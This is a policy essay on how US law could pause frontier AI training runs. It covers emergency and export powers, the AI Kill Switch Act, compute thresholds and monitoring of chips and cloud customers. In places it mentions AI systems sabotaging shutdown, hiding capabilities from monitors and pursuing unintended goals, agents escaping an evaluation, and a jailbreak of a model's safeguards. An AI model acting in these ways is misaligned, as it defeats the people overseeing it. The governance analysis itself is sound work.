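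IEEPA gives the president little basis for acting against a company that trains a model in Texas with its own staff. A determined lawyer would look for a foreign connection, such as the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced chips or the Gulf investors in several frontier developers. Blocking a chip import would be a fairly ordinary use of IEEPA and would hamper a developer's next run, but not a run on chips already installed. Freezing a company's computers because a foreign fund owns a small share of it would be much harder to defend. IEEPA also protects the exchange of informational materials, which is partly why federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under it in 2020. A developer that wanted to publish a model could try the same argument.

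The Supreme Court has since read IEEPA narrowly. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The law firm Paul Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* that the Court distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which the statute grants, from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress. A stop order is not a tax, so the ruling does not forbid one. But the Court would not find a power to tax in the word "regulate", so it seems unlikely to find a general power over domestic computing in a law about foreign transactions.

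The timing of that case should worry a designer as much as the result. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Truman lost the steel mills in less than two months, but the government collected this unlawful tax for about a year, which is half the mandate of a two-year overseer.

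An emergency under IEEPA ends when the president ends it, or after a year if he does not renew it, but presidents usually renew it. Congress can also end it by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

### The Defense Production Act

The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without a declared emergency, but he or an agency acting for him has to find that an order would promote the national defence. He can then make companies fill government orders before others, as the government did in the vaccine programme, or allocate materials, services and facilities. He can also demand information from industry.

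Allocation comes closest to a stop order. The government could assign a data centre's chips to a defence project, and the training run using them would have to wait. A 1958 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Central Eureka Mining*, offers some guide to how courts would treat the developer's losses. The owners of gold mines that Nelson's board had closed in 1942 sought compensation and lost. But if the government diverted chips only to stop a run, the developer could argue that the Act exists to supply the military, not to regulate research.

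President Biden used the Act's information power in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The department made its first demands for this information by January 2024 and proposed quarterly reports that September. A separate part of the order relied on IEEPA and told Commerce to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models.

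It never finished the rule. Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Critics had objected that a law about military supplies was a poor basis for regulating AI, but no court ruled on the objection. Acting without Congress let Biden set up a reporting duty in about three months, but it also let Trump end it with one signature. Being easy to end is partly an advantage for a temporary overseer, but a president might end its power for reasons unrelated to whether the danger has passed.

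The Act is also temporary. Congress has renewed most of it more than fifty times since 1950, so an overseer who relied on it would need Congress to keep renewing it.

### Export controls and Anthropic's models

In a letter received on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

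The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can require a licence before controlled technology leaves the country. Releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. New controls usually go through a slow public comment process, but Commerce can send one company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before.

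The two sides disagreed about the facts. Andy Jassy, head of Amazon, had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei had turned down a request to withdraw the models voluntarily.

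The order may well have gone beyond what the law allows. Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, since the weights are the technology. But people who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and American export law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already covered it.

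Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order cut them off. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had gone beyond what the export statute, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, allow. It asked the judge to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The export statute exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, which was a serious obstacle to part of the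 case.

On June 26, before the case had got far, Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the jailbreak. Lau and colleagues report that White House officials had at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate". The withdrawal removed most of the reason for a court to decide whether the order had been lawful.

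The letter worked very quickly as a stop order, but the government published no findings and set no end date, and the models returned because the two sides reached a deal. The letter also cut off allies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to models it was testing.

The same power would be weaker over a training run, and its effect would depend oddly on the nationality of the developer's staff. Commerce could require a licence before foreign nationals worked with the weights of an unfinished model. Because the letter would not restrict the computation itself, a developer with an all-American team could carry on, while one with many foreign researchers might have to stop. The letter could also remove the researchers best able to fix whatever had alarmed the government, a problem Rozenshtein raises about Anthropic's foreign staff.

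### The voluntary review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which makes much lighter demands on the companies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026, Federal Register), directs several departments to devise a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose, and the public release can come after that.

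An early draft of the order allowed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over worries about American competitiveness, and that the final order cut the period to 30 days. The order also bars reading its review provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or permits to develop or release models, so it gives nobody the right to approve or halt a training run.

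Critics argue that companies have to take part anyway. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called this bad news. Three days later, Lee (2026) published an article titled *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls served as an implicit threat behind every later request.

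That think tank regularly opposes the administration, and two companies are a small sample. Still, one refused a request and lost its best models, and the other agreed to a request two weeks later. People closer to the president also complained. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025, said that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself", though he had an interest of his own because he was about to join OpenAI. On balance, "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of how powerful models reached the market that summer, but not of training, which companies could begin without asking anyone.

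The departments finished the detailed framework in early August. The White House chose not to publish it, and it was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* about it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

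Secrecy makes the 30-day limit less firm than it seems. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that outsiders don't know when the period starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when it ends. She proposes letting the developer release the model after a fixed maximum period. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to name a law that allowed it to do so and explain why. She would also send the arrangement back to Congress if the reviewers persistently failed to report on their work.

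### What only a statute can do

| Legal basis | Who pulls the trigger | Reach over a domestic training run | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | President, by declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Imported chips and foreign interests, hardly the run itself | After a year unless renewed, or earlier by the president or Congress |
| Defense Production Act | President or an agency acting for him | Reports on the run, perhaps diversion of its chips | President withdraws the order, or the Act expires |
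| Export controls | Commerce Department, by letter | Which foreign nationals may work on or receive the model | Commerce withdraws the requirement |
| New statute | Whoever Congress names | Whatever Congress authorises, within the Constitution | On the date or condition in the text |

A president might be able to stop a run in practice by combining the existing powers. He could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, restrict foreign staff by letter and threaten the company's chip supply. But he would be using each law for a purpose it does not state, which would invite lawsuits and make it hard for the company to know what would satisfy him. Under Jackson's framework, the president's power to order a stop would be at its greatest only if a statute authorized the order.

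At least one bill in Congress would regulate training directly. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning models above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would have no fixed end date, so the Senate could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, or Congress could do so by refusing to fund its staff, without voting for an extension.

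A new statute would also face constitutional challenges. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any system for licensing weights. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor could delay a film only briefly before going to court and had to bear the burden of proof, and the procedure had to ensure a prompt judicial decision. A developer could invoke the case more easily to defend publishing a model than to defend a training run, which communicates nothing to anyone. The same procedure would suit stop orders even if the Constitution did not require it.

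### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to a general stop order. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill was still in committee at the end of November.

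It would cover an AI system if its developer used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The operator would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from answering, to cut off users and to shut the system down completely.

The trigger is a "covered incident", which can take four forms. A system might sabotage or interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down. It might act in a way its developer or operator did not intend and cause at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. It might conceal a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth form is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition would cover many ordinary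 malfunctions. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, decides that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to act. The response must be proportionate and can go as far as a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks the company's compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress.

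A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The petition fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. After notice and a hearing, defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

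The bill as introduced sets no end date for either an order or the power to issue one. It also includes no procedure for lifting an order and no standard for what a company must prove to get its system back. Suppose a company accepts a shutdown, spends three months repairing its model and then asks to restart. The Secretary could refuse, and the 60 days for challenging the original order would have passed. The company might sue over the refusal, but the bill gives it no clear right to do so.

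It is unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes. One obstacle is the revenue test, because an unreleased model has earned nothing. But OpenAI would qualify through the products it already sells, and the definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost. The government could argue that once a company qualifies, an incident with any of its large models counts. The company would have a fair case in answering that the bill ties the company, the revenue and the technology together.

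The other obstacle is that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which seems to cover the evaluation that OpenAI's agents escaped. Yet the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment that agents have escaped is no longer controlled. It does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applies. The Secretary could not settle this by rule, because the bill allows updates to the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" but not "covered incident". A short amendment would settle it by excluding tests only while the system and its effects remain inside the test environment.

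Even then, the power would be poorly suited to training runs. The listed actions concern a working system and its users. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might order a company to stop training a model further, but only after an incident. If evaluators discovered halfway through a run that a model had learned to design weapons, none of the listed incidents would have happened yet. The June dispute over Fable 5 shows the same problem, since a known jailbreak that nobody has exploited is not clearly an incident either. A statute for training runs would need to allow orders based on credible evidence of danger, with a higher standard of proof for longer orders.

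The bill would require developers to have a kill switch and let an official order them to use it. Brett Guthrie, a Republican representative, wants developers to have a switch in place, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, and the sponsors cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring one. Letting an official order its use is more contentious. The Republican senator John Kennedy wants companies, not any government, to control the switch, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports. That would leave control roughly where it was during OpenAI's pauses.

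### Orders that expire

American courts have long used emergency orders that expire automatically. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period, for good cause and with written reasons, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. After that, whoever wants the restraint to continue must persuade the judge at a hearing where both sides appear.

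This rule would reverse the default in the AI Kill Switch Act. As introduced, the bill keeps a company shut down if the Secretary ignores its petition and the company misses the court deadline. Under the 14-day rule, the order would lapse on day 14 unless the government went to court, and on day 28 unless it won a hearing. The government would have to write down its evidence within 14 days. Had the rule applied to the order against Anthropic, the controls would have expired on June 26 unless Commerce explained to a judge why it wanted more time.

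The main risk is that a dangerous run restarts because a judge was slow or did not understand the evidence. Two or four weeks may also be too short to investigate a complicated failure, though both of OpenAI's general pauses in 2026 were shorter than four weeks. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security, so the hearing might protect developers less than it seems to. But even a deferential judge would need something in writing, and Commerce published nothing of the kind in June. Short orders that a court can extend are better on balance, because a run that takes months can usually withstand a four-week interruption.

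The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, an American labour law, allows a longer pause. The president can ask a court to halt a strike or lockout that threatens national health or safety, and the injunction ends after about 80 days. President George W. Bush used it in 2002 to reopen the West Coast ports, and the employers and the union reached a deal before the injunction expired. An AI statute could allow the overseer to stop a run for 14 days on its own authority and for up to 80 days with a court's approval. To extend the pause further, the government would have to either show that the danger continued or return to Congress.

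British emergency powers also expire. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations against an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These can prohibit particular activities, which could in principle include a training run. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make new ones, and a government with a Commons majority would usually win the vote. But Parliament has to vote to keep the powers in force, whereas Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an emergency under IEEPA. British governments have been wary of using the Act. During the Covid-19 pandemic they relied on public health law and a new statute instead.

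## Deciding which training runs are covered

A law covering every training run would apply to students adjusting small models on their own laptops, so nearly all proposals cover only runs above a threshold. Most base the threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, because that determines how many chips the run needs and for how long, but nobody can predict as confidently what the finished model will be able to do.

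### How large and how long a run is

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count in the formula.

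For a model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the rule gives:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 200,000 chips need about 14. Newer chips are more than twice as fast.

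An overseer therefore has weeks to act, which is enough to read test results and call the company but barely enough for a court hearing. The time is even shorter if the overseer's rights begin only when a run crosses the threshold, because a run of just over 10²⁶ FLOP crosses it on the last day, so the law should apply to a run's planned size. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, does something like this by counting as a developer anyone who takes steps to start a run above its threshold.

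### The tests in use

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Sanders and Casar chose the same figure for their bill. Hawley and Blumenthal chose 10²⁶, the figure in Biden's executive order. The difference matters a good deal to a small office, because developers had already trained more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, and a run of that size costs only about $20 million at recent H100 rental prices.

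Some drafts consider the developer as well as the training run. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would put its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legal news site Mondaq. A revenue test exempts universities and start-ups, including well-funded companies that have nothing on sale yet. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

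Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulation should depend on how much a company spends on AI research. This would cover Safe Superintelligence, and it suits dangers that arise from a company's research as a whole, such as agents escaping from a test. But spending can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the company now spends its 2023 total about every four days. An overseer also couldn't use spending to decide which of a company's hundreds of runs to examine. Spending would work better for deciding which companies must report, with a compute threshold for deciding which runs they must report in advance.

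### Why a cost test drifts

The AI Kill Switch Act, the U.S. House bill with the shutdown orders, measures its $100 million limit at the "prevailing market price of cloud computing", as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines it. Comparing this limit with a FLOP test requires a chip rental price. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours.

The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists H100 rental prices of $6.62 an hour for the second half of 2023 and $2.82 for 2026. At those prices, the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run fell from about $460 million to about $196 million, and the compute that $100 million could buy rose from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could therefore more than double the size of a run and still stay below the $100 million limit.

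Rental prices for newer chips, however, have recently risen, which brings smaller runs under the law. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that renting an Nvidia B300 cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.19 a year later. If a B300 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost $76 million at the earlier price and $120 million at the later one, so the law would have covered it in 2026 but not in 2025. The price was even higher, at $7.72, until new American export rules left Asian data centres with chips they could no longer rent to Chinese customers. A trade measure could therefore change which domestic runs a safety law covers.

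The result also depends on which price the Secretary uses. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A run of 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $86 million at the first price and $110 million at the second. The choice of chip matters too. H200 rents had risen 160 percent since January and H100 rents only 35 percent, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

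To stop a Secretary from picking a convenient price, a statute could name a published benchmark, such as the daily assessments of American rental prices for four Nvidia chips that S&P Global Energy announced in December 2026. Those assessments leave out the chips that Google designs and uses to train its own models. The statute would also have to specify which date's price applies. The bill doesn't, so a change in prices could bring a model under the law, or remove it, long after its training had finished.

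The amount of computing a training run can use before it meets a cost test rises over time, because each dollar buys more computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that hardware improves by about 1.3 times a year for the same price. At that rate, $100 million would buy about six times as many operations after seven years. This increase keeps the number of companies covered by a cost test small, whereas a FLOP test stays at the level the legislature set.

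### How a threshold ages

A fixed FLOP threshold will miss increasingly capable models, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, after seven years (the length of the programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill) about 5 × 10²² FLOP will achieve what took 10²⁶ at the start. That much computing costs roughly $100,000 at present H100 prices. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the requirement falls to about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in twelve days.

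Nobody knows the true rate at which the computing needed for a given level of performance is falling. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed, and better data may account for a large part of the gain. An older, much-cited estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the computing needed halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about three from the falling price of running open models at a given test score, after removing the share due to cheaper hardware. The closeness of the last two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the cost of running a model and the cost of training it can fall at different rates.

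Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and estimated about sixfold a year, with great uncertainty. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author, gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In his essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. He also concedes that one of his earlier papers assumed that every developer's methods were equally good. According to a critic, that assumption could have made the paper's estimated rate as much as nine times too high.

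The highest figure that advocates of strict limits use comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far, and combines the trends using subjective weights.

| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate | FLOP needed to match 10²⁶ after two years | After seven years |
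|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 1 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²² |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 60× | MIRI | 3 × 10²² | 4 × 10¹³ |

The last figure in the right-hand column is absurdly small, since an H100 performs that many operations in a tenth of a second. A rate of sixty times a year may describe a short burst of catching up, but it can't continue for seven years. Catching up still matters most for a threshold, because an overseer wants to know how little compute the next developer needs to repeat a dangerous result. Part of the speed comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 percent of its training compute. An overseer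 might slow catching up a little by preventing developers from distilling the strongest models.

Some evidence also suggests that small runs gain less from better methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with a previous estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. Ho finds this plausible, but notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP while the conclusions extend to 10²³. If the estimate holds, the seven-year figures in the table overstate how soon a hobbyist could train a dangerous model.

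The spread is less of a problem for an overseer with a two-year mandate. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ will still cover nearly every run at the end of the mandate that could match a 10²⁶ run at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold or tenfold each year, the threshold won't. This is a reason to start at 10²⁵, even though the office would have more runs to review.

### Whether the threshold should fall or rise

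Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below the threshold, governments have to lower it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues instead that the threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, which a few companies train once or twice a year.

The disagreement is about which danger the law should address. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous in 2029 as in 2027, even if it has become cheaper to train, and a rising threshold would exempt it. But a capability that nobody has seen before will probably appear first in one of the largest runs, and an office that also had to examine hundreds of ordinary runs might miss it. A temporary office with borrowed staff should probably give priority to this second danger.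 Lowering the threshold also has a practical limit, because smaller undeclared runs are harder to detect.

### What the operation count misses

The factor-of-six rule of thumb fits pretraining. Computing for reinforcement learning is harder to count, because generating and scoring the model's attempts also takes computing, sometimes on separate chips. A developer that counted only the computing for parameter updates could report much less than it used.

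The European guidelines let developers calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieve. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, applies this method. The models' developers used smaller training runs to estimate that their chips achieved about 85 percent of maximum speed in continued pretraining but only 35 percent in the first stage of reinforcement learning. They also counted 32 extra chips that ran another model to score the answers. An error in the estimated percentages changes the total in proportion, so an overseer should ask for the measurements behind them.

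Even a correct total of training compute has become a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on an existing model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A threshold that counted each round separately would miss nearly all fine-tuning. California's 2025 law on frontier models has a better rule, which adds the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to that of the original run.

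No way of counting training compute will cover the computing a model does after training. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that heavy use of such computing might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one that needed 10²⁶, and finds that none of the threshold laws it compares imposes a duty based on computing at the time of use. The hundredfold figure is an illustration, and the tradeoff between the two kinds of computing will vary with the task. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of computing at the time of use may need large clusters, which an overseer would be watching anyway.

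The researcher Sara Hooker calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain. She is right that a threshold can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, but it can help an overseer decide which runs to examine first. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so training remains much easier to monitor than deployment. The rules could also require companies to report a smaller run if its test results came close to those of models above the threshold.

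### Who may change the threshold

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to reach companies whose work could advance cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities, and how developers release their models' weights. This list would limit the Secretary only weakly, because the Secretary could also consider anything else that seems relevant.

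The obvious risk is favouritism. A Secretary could lower the threshold to catch a company that had quarrelled with the White House, or raise it to spare a friendly one. Congress could cancel the rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, but the president could veto the resolution to protect his own administration's rule. Updates may also come less often than once a year, because federal agencies usually have to invite and answer public comments, which often takes more than a year, and companies can then sue.

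Under the US Senate bill, by contrast, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill neither sets a deadline for a vote nor exempts the resolution from the filibuster, so 41 senators could keep the old definition in place by refusing to end debate. Companies would be well protected from sudden changes, but the threshold could easily stay at 10²⁶ for all seven years. The same obstacle would stop the department from raising it if the programme filled up with routine models.

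The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this kind of quick revision and proposes using tests of finished models to set the threshold.

An American statute could get much of the same speed by setting a range, perhaps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and letting the overseer move the threshold within it by publishing an order that gives reasons. Moving the threshold outside the range would require a joint resolution. Legislators who mainly feared industry capture could also require congressional approval for any increase, and those who mainly feared presidential abuse could require it for any decrease. Requiring approval for both would bring back the deadlock of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

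## Monitoring training runs from one office

To monitor a training run, an overseer has to know who owns the chips, where they are, who is using them and what for. No American agency collects all of this information today, but much of it already exists, and an overseer could draw on seven sources.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Who holds the data | Exists today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
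| Chip register | Who owns large stocks of chips, and where | What the chips are doing | Chip sellers, and the Commerce Department for licensed exports | In fragments |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents a lot of computing | Developers that own their data centres | Cloud providers | As billing data |
| Advance declaration | Planned size, dates and safety tests | Anything the developer leaves out | Developer | Partly in the EU, not under US federal law |
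| Power and network data | How busy a site is, perhaps whether it is training | What the model is learning | Utilities and data-centre operators | Ordinary metering yes, detection of training only in research |
| Inspection on site | Whether equipment and records match the declaration | Events that leave no record | Inspectors | For some exported goods, not for training runs |
| Resident evaluators | Test results, incidents, working practices | Whatever the company withholds | Evaluators and the company | Voluntarily, at Anthropic |
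| Staff reports | Concealment and intent | Secrets that few employees know | Whoever receives the report | Some legal protection in California and the EU |

### Chips and their locations

An overseer could keep a register of training chips because so few factories make them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Under his proposal, each chip would carry a permanent serial number, and each holder would be responsible for it until the next holder took it over. Data-centre operators buy most of these chips and should find it easy to report transfers. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips when he wrote, and governments may never locate them all.

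The US government knows more about some chips meant for foreign buyers than about chips at home. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, although none had shipped. The government could not produce a comparable list of chips in Texas.

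Chips can also end up in places that export records don't show. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, and Commerce did not blacklist the company until November 2026.

A location check could catch some diversions earlier. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check can show that a chip has left the region where its owner claims to keep it, but not what the chip is computing. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips,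 according to Lau and colleagues. Legislators were also trying to use the annual defence bill to pass parts of the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory for exported chips. A domestic overseer would gain less from location checks, since the data centres that can hold a frontier run are too large to hide.

### Cloud customers

Two 2024 papers make much of the case for working through computing companies. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. Heim and others proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers keep records for the government, check who their customers are, and cut customers off if the law requires it.

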